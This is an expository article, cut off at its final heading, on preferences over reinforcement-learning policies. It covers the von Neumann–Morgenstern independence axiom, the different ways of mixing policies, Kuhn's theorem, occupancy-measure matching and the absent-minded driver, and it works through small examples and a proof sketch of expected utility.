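# Preferences over mixtures of policies: the independence axiom and its alternatives in reinforcement learning

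## What is a preference over policies?

A preference over policies ranks policies from better to worse, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act well by interacting with its surroundings. Designers usually give it a goal by attaching a number, the reward, to each step it takes and having it maximise the expected total. A preference over policies is a more general way to describe a goal because it doesn't assume that any numbers lie behind the ranking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the standard axioms for ranking options whose outcomes depend on chance in the 1940s, and reinforcement learning researchers have since applied them to policies. One of these axioms, independence, concerns how the ranking of two alternatives is affected when each is randomly mixed with the same third alternative.

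### Agents, environments and rewards

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, divides the world into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step the agent receives some information about the environment and selects an action. One step later it receives a single-number reward and new information. Anything the agent cannot change at will counts as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors and the computation of its reward.

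The information is a *state* in the strict sense if it includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. This is called the Markov property. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward rule and, usually, a discount factor. One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and a reward of −3 if its battery goes flat and someone has to rescue it.

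A policy for an MDP gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a policy the same way. For example, a policy for the can-collecting robot might be to always search when the battery is high, and to recharge with probability 0.9 and search with probability 0.1 when it is low. A policy is *deterministic* if it always chooses the same action in a given state, and *stochastic* otherwise.

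The *return* is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0, only the next reward matters, and as it approaches 1, the distant future matters nearly as much as the present. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

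Any reward rule therefore ranks policies by their expected return. We can also start with a ranking and ask whether some reward rule would produce it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) does this, and counts an ordering of policies as one kind of "task". Its motivating example is a small grid with a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal quickly" identifies the best behaviour, but doesn't specify whether walking straight into the fire is worse than standing still at the start. An ordering of all the policies specifies that too. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) also treats a task primarily as an ordering of policies.

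### From a policy to a lottery over histories

In many problems the agent doesn't observe the state, only something like a camera image or a line of text. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) therefore drops the Markov assumption and works with observations. A *history* is a sequence of observations and actions, $o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots$, and a complete history is also called a trajectory. The environment $e$ gives the probability of each next observation after the history so far. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after the history so far, including the latest observation.

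Put the two together and every history of length $n$ has a definite probability:

$$D_n^{\pi}(o_1, a_1, \dots, o_n, a_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} e(o_i \mid o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})\;\pi(a_i \mid o_1, a_1, \dots, o_i).$$

The environment produces $o_1$ with some probability, the policy then selects $a_1$ with some probability, and so on to the end. The formula multiplies these probabilities to give the probability of the whole trajectory. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) constructs a distribution of this kind by working backward. In its construction, the distribution over trajectories that follows a given history is the average of the distributions that follow each possible action, weighted by the policy's probabilities.

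A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes, which here are complete histories. For a given environment, each policy yields exactly one lottery, so any ranking of lotteries gives a ranking of policies.

### Two decisions, four histories

Bowling and colleagues test the axioms in a very small environment that illustrates this. The agent chooses L or R twice, and then the interaction ends. The four complete histories are LL, LR, RL and RR. Nothing in the environment is random and the observations carry no information, so the probability of a history is the product of just two factors, the probability of the first action and the probability of the second action given the first.

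We can compare a deterministic policy that plays L first and R second, whatever came before, with a stochastic policy that plays L first with probability 3/4. If the stochastic policy's first action was L, it plays L again with probability 1/3, and if its first action was R, it plays L with probability 1/2.

| History | Deterministic policy | Stochastic policy |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 × 0 = 0 | 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 |
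| LR | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 |
| RL | 0 × 0 = 0 | 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 |
| RR | 0 × 1 = 0 | 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 |

Suppose each L gives a reward of 1, each R gives 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The four returns are 1.9, 1, 0.9 and 0. The deterministic policy has an expected return of 1 and the stochastic one 1.0875, so the stochastic policy ranks higher under this reward. Someone who wants the two actions to differ, with L first, would prefer the deterministic policy.

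Every lottery over the four histories in this environment comes from some policy. The policy starts with L with the combined probability of LL and LR, then chooses the second action with the conditional probabilities the lottery implies. This works because the environment has no randomness of its own. If it tossed a fair coin between the two decisions, no policy could make heads come up more than half the time, so many lotteries over histories would be out of reach. Bowling and colleagues define preferences over all lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, reachable or not, because they want to state a goal before the agent's environment is specified.

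Different policies can also produce the same lottery. A deterministic policy here specifies the first action, the second action after L, and the second action after R. The eight deterministic policies yield only four lotteries, because a policy's instruction for what to do after R has no effect if the policy starts with L.

### The axioms

Write $A \succeq B$ for "lottery $A$ is at least as good as lottery $B$", or, as the literature has it, $A$ is *weakly preferred* to $B$. If $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq A$ both hold, the two are equally good; this is *indifference*, written $A \sim B$. If $A \succeq B$ holds and $B \succeq A$ does not, $A$ is *strictly preferred*, written $A \succ B$. Two conditions make such a relation a ranking:

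- *Completeness*: for any $A$ and $B$, either $A \succeq B$ or $B \succeq A$, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$, then $A \succeq C$.

Mathematicians call a relation with both properties a total preorder. This is the first axiom in *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which checks the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory by computer. Completeness is a strong assumption because a person may have no way to compare two options, such as an apple and a banana. This is different from being indifferent between them, which means having compared them and found them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) mentions a walk on the beach and eating breakfast as experiences that may have no common measure. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously has a reason to reject completeness even when no chance is involved.

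The remaining two axioms are about mixtures. For a probability $p$, the mixture $pA + (1-p)C$ is the lottery that draws a history from $A$ with probability $p$ and from $C$ otherwise. (For lotteries this is unambiguous; a pair of policies can be mixed in more than one way.)

*Independence*: for all $A$, $B$ and $C$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$A \succeq B \quad\text{if and only if}\quad pA + (1-p)C \;\succeq\; pB + (1-p)C.$$

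Bowling and colleagues explain independence with an apple, a banana and some chocolate. You first choose between the apple and the banana. You then choose between two coins with the same weighting. On heads, one coin gives you the apple and the other gives you the banana, and on tails both give you chocolate. Under independence, your choice of coin has to match your choice of fruit, however the coins are weighted. You get chocolate on tails either way, so your choice makes a difference only on heads, where it is again a choice between the apple and the banana. Anyone who rejects this argument has to hold that the chocolate they might have got can affect how good the apple is, or that the spread of possible results matters in its own right.

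The same reasoning applies in the L/R environment. Let $A$ be LL for certain, $B$ be LR for certain, and $C$ be RR for certain, and mix $A$ and $B$ each half and half with $C$. The two mixtures come from policies that choose the first action by a fair coin toss and play R after R, and that differ only in what they do after L. So independence here implies that the ranking of the two continuations after L does not depend on how likely the agent was to start with R.

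Independence runs in both directions, and the halves can come apart. Going from left to right only, $A \succeq B$ guarantees that the mixture with $A$ is at least as good as the mixture with $B$. Colaço Carr and colleagues call this weaker property *consistency*. It rules out reversals, but it lets a strict preference for $A$ over $B$ dissolve into a tie once $C$ is mixed in, which full independence forbids. (Their name for full independence is "convexity", a word that means other things elsewhere in this literature.)

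*Continuity*: if $A \succeq B \succeq C$, there is some $p$ between 0 and 1 for which

$$pA + (1-p)C \sim B.$$

Suppose you prefer apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate, and a weighted coin gives you either an apple or chocolate. You should prefer the coin to a guaranteed banana if the coin nearly always gives an apple, and prefer the banana if the coin nearly always gives chocolate. Continuity requires that some weighting in between makes you indifferent between the coin and the banana. A person with a dangerous chocolate allergy might choose the banana over any coin that could give chocolate, while still preferring an apple to a banana. No weighting would make that person indifferent, so continuity fails. Colaço Carr and colleagues call continuity "interpolation".

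A relation that satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries by *expected utility*. That is, we can assign a number to each history so that the better lottery always has the higher probability-weighted average of these numbers.

### Same histories, same rank

The axioms concern lotteries, so applying them to policies requires one more assumption, which Bowling and colleagues state separately: in a given environment, $\pi_1$ is weakly preferred to $\pi_2$ if and only if there is some length $N$ such that $D_n^{\pi_1} \succeq D_n^{\pi_2}$ for every $n \ge N$. The condition on $N$ is for interactions that never end, and Bowling and colleagues say other ways of handling infinite sequences would also work. In the L/R environment, which ends after two decisions, a single comparison is enough to rank two policies.

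It follows that two policies with the same distribution over histories are equally good. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already made this a separate axiom, the "irrelevance of unrealizable actions". He ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy, because a policy on its own has no fixed rank. If an environment has two regions with no path between them, one policy may be better than another when the agent starts in the first region and worse when it starts in the second. Comparing policies therefore always requires a starting point as well as an environment.

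An example from the 2021 paper by Abel and colleagues, which Bowling and colleagues call the "steady state" case, shows most clearly what the assumption excludes. There are two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The agent starts in $s_0$. A designer declares that only one policy is acceptable, $\pi_{21}$, which takes $a_2$ in $s_0$ and $a_1$ in $s_1$. Another policy, $\pi_{22}$, takes $a_2$ in both states. Taking $a_2$ in $s_0$ keeps the agent there, so an agent that follows either policy never reaches $s_1$. Every history with positive probability consists only of visits to $s_0$, where the policies agree, so the product formula gives the same lottery for both. Their expected returns are therefore equal under any reward rule, and no choice of rewards can rank $\pi_{21}$ above $\pi_{22}$.

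One could take this as a limit on what rewards can express. Bowling and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the designer's request, which violates the assumption that policies are ranked by the histories they produce. They find it odd for a goal to depend on outcomes that cannot occur. The request still makes some sense, because people do care how a machine would behave in an emergency, even one that never happens. Usually they care because they are not certain that it won't happen. If the environment has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of sending the agent to $s_1$ on its first move, the two lotteries differ, so the designer may rank $\pi_{21}$ strictly higher. If the designer accepts independence, that ranking is the same for every $\varepsilon$ above zero and becomes a tie only when $\varepsilon$ is zero. A designer who values a good disposition for its own sake, even when $\varepsilon$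 is zero, has a goal that this framework cannot represent.

Two policies can also tie at the start but not later. Suppose that in the L/R environment LR is the best history and RR is better than RL. Two policies both play L and then R, but after a first move of R, one would play R and the other L. Judged from the start, they are equally good. Colaço Carr and colleagues count a policy as *optimal* only if it does at least as well as every alternative from each history that some policy could bring about, including a first move of R, so only the policy that would continue with R can be optimal.

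A more recent objection concerns who does the randomising. Pitis (2026) argues in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that an agent should weakly prefer its own stochastic policy to an imposed lottery with the same odds over outcomes, because an agent that makes the choice itself can still change course.

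## What does it mean to mix two policies?

The mixture $pA + (1-p)C$ of two lotteries has a single meaning, but "mixing two policies" can refer to any of three operations:

- A *draw-once mixture* picks one of the policies at random before the first step, and the agent follows that policy to the end.
- A *per-step mixture* is a single policy whose action probabilities at every step are the weighted average of those of its components.
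- An *occupancy-matching policy* depends only on the current state, and takes each action in each state as often, in expectation, as the draw-once mixture does.

When there is only one decision to make, the three ways of mixing two policies produce the same lottery over histories. With two or more decisions, they can produce different lotteries, so someone whose preferences satisfy every axiom may still prefer one mixture to another.

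### Always L and always R

In the L/R environment, the policies "always L" and "always R" can be mixed with equal weights in two ways. In the draw-once mixture, a fair coin toss before the first decision selects one policy for the whole episode, so LL and RR each occur with probability 1/2. In the per-step mixture, a new toss selects L or R at each decision, so each of the four histories has probability 1/4.

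Suppose someone wants the two actions to match and so assigns utility 1 to LL and RR and 0 to LR and RL. "Always L" and "always R" are each worth 1, and so is their draw-once mixture. Their per-step mixture is worth only 1/2, because half the time it produces LR or RL, which neither policy produces on its own.

The probability of a history is a product with one factor for each decision. Drawing a policy once averages the products, which for LL gives ½(1 × 1) + ½(0 × 0) = 1/2. Per-step mixing averages the factors and then multiplies them, which gives ½ × ½ = 1/4. The two calculations agree whenever the policies differ at no more than one decision along any history.

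### Kuhn's theorem

In game theory, a player with a *mixed strategy* draws one deterministic policy at random before play and follows it throughout, while a player with a *behavioural strategy* randomises at each decision. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with *perfect recall* can replace any mixed strategy with a behavioural strategy that gives each outcome the same probability as the mixed strategy did. Perfect recall means that at each decision the player remembers everything they knew and did at earlier decisions.

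The replacement has an explicit formula, which Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, use to train game-playing agents. Let the draw-once mixture pick policy $\pi_i$ with probability $\lambda_i$. For a history $h$ that ends with the latest observation, let $x_i(h)$ be the product of the probabilities that $\pi_i$ gives to the actions in $h$, or 1 if there are no actions yet. The equivalent policy is

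$$\sigma(a \mid h) = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i\, x_i(h)\, \pi_i(a \mid h)}{\sum_i \lambda_i\, x_i(h)}.$$

Like the per-step mixture, this is an average of the components' action probabilities, but its weights change as the history unfolds. By Bayes' rule, $\lambda_i x_i(h)$ divided by the sum in the denominator is the probability that the initial draw picked $\pi_i$, given the history so far. The per-step mixture keeps the original weights even when the history has ruled out one of the components.

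In the example, both products equal 1 before the first action, so $\sigma$ chooses L or R with equal probability. After L, the product for "always R" is 0, so all the weight moves to "always L" and $\sigma$ plays L again. Likewise, $\sigma$ plays R again after R. It therefore produces LL and RR half the time each, as the draw-once mixture does.

The weights usually shift less abruptly. Suppose we mix "always L" half and half with the earlier stochastic policy, which plays L first with probability 3/4 and, after L, plays L again with probability 1/3. The equivalent policy starts with L with probability 7/8. An initial L is more likely under "always L", so after an initial L the weight on "always L" rises from 1/2 to 4/7, and the probability of a second L is 4/7 × 1 + 3/7 × 1/3 = 5/7. LL therefore has probability 7/8 × 5/7 = 5/8, halfway between its probabilities under the two components, 1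 and 1/4. The per-step mixture leaves the weights at 1/2 and gives LL a probability of 7/12.

We can show that the formula works in general by multiplying $\sigma$'s action probabilities along a history. The numerator at each decision is the denominator at the next, so everything cancels except the last numerator, which is $\sum_i \lambda_i x_i$ for the complete history. Multiplying by the environment's probabilities, which are the same for every component, gives the history's probability under the draw-once mixture. The formula for $\sigma$ doesn't depend on the environment, so the same policy is equivalent to the mixture in every environment. Game theorists likewise call two strategies equivalent if they reach each point of a game with equal probability whatever the opponents do. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) uses this definition and extends the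 theorem to players who are unaware of parts of the game.

The distinction matters for systems that learn by playing against themselves. In *fictitious play*, each player repeatedly works out a best response to the opponents' average past behaviour, and the average is a draw-once mixture. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) describes each update as equivalent to choosing, before every game, between the previous average strategy and the new best response. Computing the average exactly requires visiting every situation a player can face, which takes too much computation in a large game. Heinrich and Silver's agents instead record the actions of their successive best responses over whole games and train a neural network to imitate them. The agents don't have to compute the weights, because a strategy that reaches a situation more often also contributes more of the examples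 recorded there.

### Matching the occupancy measure

Kuhn's policy may need the whole history, whereas a policy for an MDP normally uses only the current state. A policy of that kind can't always reproduce the draw-once mixture's distribution over histories, but it can reproduce the mixture's *occupancy measure*. Write $d(s,a)$ for the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with a visit at time $t$ counting as $\gamma^t$. For a draw-once mixture, $d$ is the weighted average of the components' occupancy measures. The matching policy takes each action in proportion to these counts:

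$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d(s,a')}.$$

*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves that this policy has the occupancy measure $d$, whatever policy or mixture $d$ came from.

With finitely many states and $\gamma < 1$, the proof is short. Let $d(s)$ be the sum of $d(s,a)$ over the actions, $\rho(s)$ the probability of starting in $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability of moving to $s'$. A visit to $s'$ either happens at the start or follows a visit to some other state-action pair one step earlier, so

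$$d(s') = \rho(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, P(s' \mid s,a).$$

This holds for any way of choosing actions, with or without memory, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. By the definition of the matching policy, $d(s,a) = d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$. Substituting this into the equation gives a system of linear equations in the numbers $d(s)$. The matching policy's visit counts solve the same system, which has only one solution, so the two sets of counts are equal.

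*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits Borkar with proving the discounted version in 1988, though Laroche and colleagues knew of no formal proof before their own. Researchers have long relied on the discounted version to solve constrained problems by linear programming. Laroche and colleagues also treat problems without discounting, where the expected number of visits can be infinite, and give the exact condition under which a match exists.

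Matching the occupancy measure preserves the expected return of any reward that depends only on the current state and action, because that return is $\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r(s,a)$. It preserves the distribution over histories only in special cases, depending on what the state records. We can check this in the L/R environment, leaving out discounting because there are only two steps.

Suppose first that the state records the first action, so that the second decision happens in the state "after L" or the state "after R". Under the draw-once mixture of "always L" and "always R", the agent reaches "after L" and takes L there with probability 1/2, and it never takes R there. The matching policy therefore always plays L in "after L" and, by the same reasoning, R in "after R", which makes it the same as Kuhn's policy.

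Now suppose the state records only whether this is the first or the second decision. At the second decision, the draw-once mixture plays L and R with equal probability, so the matching policy does the same, but independently of its first choice.

| Operation | LL | LR | RL | RR | Value if the actions should match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw once | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average at each step | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
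| Match occupancy, state records the first action | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Match occupancy, state records only the step | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

If each L earns a reward of 1, all four rows have an expected return of 1. The value of matching actions falls to 1/2 in the last row, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because when the state records only the step, a reward for the current state and action can't depend on whether the second action repeats the first. When the state does record the first action, we can reward repetition directly, and the occupancy-matching policy earns all of that reward while the per-step mixture earns half. So per-step mixing can change the expected return even when the goal is an ordinary sum of rewards.

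An example from Laroche and colleagues shows how much the histories can differ. There is one state, where the agent either continues or ends the episode. A policy with memory continues nine times and then stops, so every episode lasts exactly ten steps. Without discounting, it visits the state ten times for each time it stops, so the matching policy stops with probability 1/10 at every step. Its episodes still last ten steps on average, but one in ten ends after the first step and only about 4% last exactly ten. The matching policy also depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the final step counts for less, and the probability of stopping falls to about 0.06.

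For many purposes these differences don't matter. A learning agent usually changes its policy between episodes, so its stored experience comes from many policies. Laroche and colleagues treat such a dataset as a draw-once mixture, which picks one of those policies at the start of each episode. A single memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure as this mixture, so theorems about data from one policy extend to data from many. Laroche and colleagues warn that this doesn't carry over to methods that learn from whole trajectories, such as Decision Transformers, which predict actions from the return that a trajectory later achieved.

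### When the agent forgets

Kuhn's theorem needs perfect recall, and the L/R environment shows why. Suppose the agent forgets its first action. It plays L first with probability $p$ and L second with probability $q$, and $q$ can't depend on the first action. Ruling out LR requires $p = 0$ or $q = 1$, and ruling out RL requires $p = 1$ or $q = 0$. To satisfy both, the agent must always play L or always play R, so no behavioural strategy produces LL and RR with probability $1/2$ each. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) uses a one-player game of this form to show that the theorem fails without perfect recall, and *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves in a more general setting that behavioural strategies are as powerful as mixed ones only if the player has perfect recall.

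A forgetful agent could still carry out the draw-once mixture if something stored the result of the coin toss for it. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) excludes mixed strategies because they would give the agent a kind of memory it is supposed to lack.

Conversely, when an agent forgets, there can be a behavioural strategy that no draw-once mixture reproduces. The standard example is the absent-minded driver from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A man in a bar plans his drive home. The second highway exit takes him home, which is worth 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

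He has two deterministic policies, to exit whenever he can or never to exit, and their payoffs are 0 and 1. Neither gets him home. If he tosses a coin in the bar to pick one of them, his expected payoff is an average of 0 and 1, so no draw-once mixture is worth more than 1. But he can also randomise at each exit. If he continues with probability $p$ each time, he gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and reaches the motel with probability $p^2$, so his expected payoff is

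$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The maximum is 4/3, at $p = 2/3$. Even flipping a fair coin at each exit yields 1.25. The best plan is a per-step mixture of his two deterministic policies and does better than both, whereas the per-step mixture in the L/R example did worse than both of its components.

Piccione and Rubinstein were mainly interested in a puzzle about whether the driver would keep to his plan. If he can't randomise, the best plan is never to exit. But when he reaches an exit, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving now is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he expects from his plan. He has learned nothing new, since he knew he would reach an exit. The conflict remains if he can randomise. Under the best plan he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so at any exit he gives probability 0.6 to its being the first.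 If he then chooses a new probability of continuing from that point on, the best choice is 1/3 instead of 2/3.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that planning and acting involve different considerations but deny that there is any paradox. The calculation that gives 1/3 assumes that the driver's new choice at an exit also applies at the other exit if he has not reached it yet. Suppose instead that he chooses only for the exit in front of him, and takes it as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other. If this is the first exit, continuing is worth ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2 and leaving is worth 0. If it is the second, continuing is worth 1 and leaving is worth 4. He is at the first exit with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, so continuing and leaving both have an expected value of 1.6, and he has no reason to abandon the plan.

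Piccione and Rubinstein reproduce Isbell's 1957 result that a behavioural strategy can be strictly better than every deterministic one only if the problem involves *absentmindedness*, meaning that the agent can't tell apart two decisions on the same history. Ordinary forgetting isn't enough. For example, an agent in the L/R environment that forgets its first action but knows it is making its second decision isn't absentminded. It can play L both times, which is worth 1.

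Memoryless policies in reinforcement learning often create absentmindedness, because an agent may receive the same observation many times in one history. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example with two hidden states that look identical and two actions, A and B. In one state, A gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while B gives $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is. In the other state, the effects of A and B are swapped.

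A deterministic memoryless policy has to repeat one action forever. At best it earns $R$ once and then loses $R$ at every later step, which gives a return of −8 when $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The other deterministic policy loses $R$ at every step, for a return of −10, so drawing one of the two at the start has an expected return between −10 and −8. Choosing A or B with equal probability at each step has an expected return of 0. Singh and colleagues point out that this advantage grows without limit as $R$ increases.

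Even so, randomisation is a poor substitute for memory here. An agent that alternates between A and B can lose only on its first step and earns $R$ at every step after that, so its return is at least 8. But it has to remember which action comes next. A good memoryless policy can also be hard to find. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that finding the best one is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently as problems grow.

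Colaço Carr and colleagues give a condition under which a policy with limited memory is optimal, provided that the preferences satisfy consistency. For each group of histories of the same length that the agent can't tell apart, some single action must be optimal after every history in the group. The forgetful L/R agent doesn't meet this condition when its actions should match, since L is the only optimal action after L and R the only one after R. "Always L" still earns the full payoff from the start, but it isn't optimal under their definition, because it does badly after a first move of R. Since the condition compares only histories of the same length, it allows the agent to use the number of steps so far, and so doesn't cover the absent-minded driver.

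### The operation in the axioms

The mixture axioms refer to draw-once mixtures. Suppose two policies produce the lotteries $A$ and $C$. If the agent draws the first policy with probability $p$ and the second otherwise, then follows the drawn policy to the end, the resulting lottery is exactly $pA + (1-p)C$. Kuhn's policy yields the same lottery when the agent remembers its history. A per-step mixture also yields a lottery to which the axioms apply, but that lottery generally differs from $pA + (1-p)C$.

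Applying independence to per-step mixtures therefore produces violations that don't come from anyone's preferences. For the person who wants the two actions to match, "always L" and "always R" are equally good, so independence requires them to stay equally good when we mix each half and half with "always R". Under per-step mixing, the first becomes a fair coin flip at each decision, worth 1/2, while the second remains "always R", worth 1. With draw-once mixtures, both mixtures are worth 1.

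In the driver's case, per-step mixing reverses the ranking. Never exiting is better than always exiting. But if we mix each of them with never exiting, giving never exiting a weight of 2/3, the mixture that includes always exiting becomes the driver's best plan, worth 4/3, while the other is still worth 1. Someone who took these for the mixtures in the axiom would conclude that the driver's preferences can't be an expected utility. Yet Piccione and Rubinstein assume from the start that his preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and 4/3 is itself an expected utility. With draw-once mixing, the two mixtures are worth 2/3 and 1 respectively, in the order that independence requires.

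We can safely replace a draw-once mixture with its occupancy-matching policy if we already know that the goal is a sum of rewards for the current state and action. We can't use the replacement to find out whether a goal has that form, because we would be assuming that two policies with the same occupancy measure are equally good, and the person who wants matching actions may disagree.

Pitis uses the draw-once reading in his version of the axiom. He applies independence only to lotteries over deterministic plans, with the plan drawn before the agent begins. He excludes the agent's own random choices because his entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for randomizing among actions, would otherwise violate independence.

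## Why rank mixtures, and what follows from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms?

Suppose someone ranks the four histories in the L/R environment with LL first, then LR, RL and RR. We don't know from this order how much better LL is than LR, so we can't work out whether a policy that yields LL half the time and RR half the time is better than one that always yields LR. To find out, we have to ask how the person ranks mixtures. If the answers satisfy the four axioms, they determine a number for each history, apart from the choice of scale, and one lottery ranks above another exactly when its average number is higher.

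### How mixtures reveal strength of preference

Suppose you prefer A to B and C to D. A fair coin gives you B on heads and D on tails, and you may improve one of the two outcomes. You can replace B with A, which gives ½A + ½D, or replace D with C, which gives ½B + ½C. Each improvement takes effect with probability ½, so if you are indifferent between them, the step from B to A is worth as much to you as the step from D to C.

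Bowling and colleagues reach the same condition from the other direction. They suppose that a utility $u$ exists and rearrange the claim that the two steps are equal:

$$u(A) - u(B) = u(C) - u(D)$$
$$\tfrac12 u(A) + \tfrac12 u(D) = \tfrac12 u(B) + \tfrac12 u(C)$$

The two sides of the second line are the expected utilities of the two mixtures, so the claim amounts to $\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 D \sim \tfrac12 B + \tfrac12 C$, which contains no utilities. Unequal steps can be compared using a weighted coin. If the step from B to A is worth twice the step from D to C, you should be indifferent between making the larger improvement with probability 1/3 and the smaller one with probability 2/3.

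For example, the earlier reward of 1 for each L with $\gamma = 0.9$ gives the histories LL, LR, RL and RR returns of 1.9, 1, 0.9 and 0. Choosing L second adds 0.9 whatever the first action was. An agent with this reward is therefore indifferent between tossing a coin for its first action and then repeating it, and tossing a coin and then doing the opposite, since both are worth 0.95. Someone who ranks the four histories in the same order but strictly prefers repeating must have a different utility.

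"Strength" here means willingness to trade one chance for another, so it includes any attitude to risk. A person might say that a second thousand dollars would please them as much as the first, but still prefer a certain thousand dollars to an even chance of two thousand or nothing. Their utility then rises less with the second thousand than with the first.

### The theorem and its proof

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a number $u(h)$ for each history such that

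$$A \succeq B \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_h A(h)\,u(h) \ge \sum_h B(h)\,u(h).$$

These numbers are unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ranking lotteries by expected utility satisfies independence because mixing A and B with the same C multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by $p > 0$, which can't change the sign of that difference.

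The other direction takes more work. With finitely many histories, the proof goes as follows.

1. *Fix a best and a worst lottery.* By completeness and transitivity, some history $b$ is at least as good as every other, and some history $w$ is at least as bad. Take any lottery and replace its histories with $b$ one at a time. By independence, no replacement makes the lottery worse, and at the end it gives $b$ for certain. So $b$ is at least as good as any lottery and, by the same argument, $w$ is at least as bad. If $b \sim w$, all lotteries tie and a constant utility will do. Otherwise $b \succ w$.

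2. *Show that more chance of the best is better.* Write $M(p)$ for the mixture $pb + (1-p)w$. Since $b \succ w$, mixing both with $w$ gives $M(p) \succ w$ for every $p$ above 0, by independence. If $q$ is smaller than $p$, we can produce $M(q)$ by mixing $M(p)$ with some $w$. Independence then gives $M(p) \succ M(q)$, because replacing part of $M(p)$ with something strictly worse makes it strictly worse.

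3. *Calibrate every other lottery.* Any lottery $A$ lies between $b$ and $w$, so continuity supplies a $p$ for which $M(p) \sim A$. Step 2 guarantees that there is only one. Call it $u(A)$. By transitivity, $A \succeq B$ exactly when $M(u(A)) \succeq M(u(B))$, which holds exactly when $u(A) \ge u(B)$.

4. *Show that the number is linear.* In the mixture $pA + (1-p)B$, replace $A$ with $M(u(A))$ and then $B$ with $M(u(B))$. By independence, each replacement leaves the mixture equally good. The result contains only $b$ and $w$, and the probability of $b$ is $p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(B)$. So this is the utility of the mixture. Splitting a lottery into its histories in this way gives the expected utility formula.

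The scale is unique once we choose the values for $b$ and $w$, because any other utility $v$ that respects mixtures has to satisfy $v(A) = u(A)\,v(b) + (1-u(A))\,v(w)$. With infinitely many histories, there may be no best or worst history, but any two lotteries of unequal rank can serve as reference points. If $A$ is better than both, we find its utility from the mixture of $A$ and the lower reference point that ranks equal to the upper one.

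In the L/R example, $b$ is LL and $w$ is RR. LR is as good as a mixture of LL and RR that gives LL probability 1/1.9, or about 0.53, and RL is as good as one that gives LL probability about 0.47. The earlier stochastic policy, which yields LL, LR, RL and RR with probabilities 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, has utility of about 0.57. Multiplying the unrounded utility by 1.9 recovers the policy's expected return of 1.0875.

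*From Axioms to Algorithms* verifies the theorem with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. People still have to check that the axioms are the intended ones, and the paper's continuity axiom is too strong. In both the text and the code, it applies to lotteries $A \succeq B \succeq C$ with $A \succ C$, and requires one mixture of $A$ and $C$ that is strictly better than $B$ and another that is strictly worse. If $B$ is $A$ itself, the axiom requires a mixture of $A$ and $C$ that is strictly better than $A$, but independence makes every such mixture strictly worse. The axioms as written therefore hold only for someone who is indifferent between all lotteries. The usual version avoids the problem by requiring $A \succ B \succ C$.

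### Mixture sets

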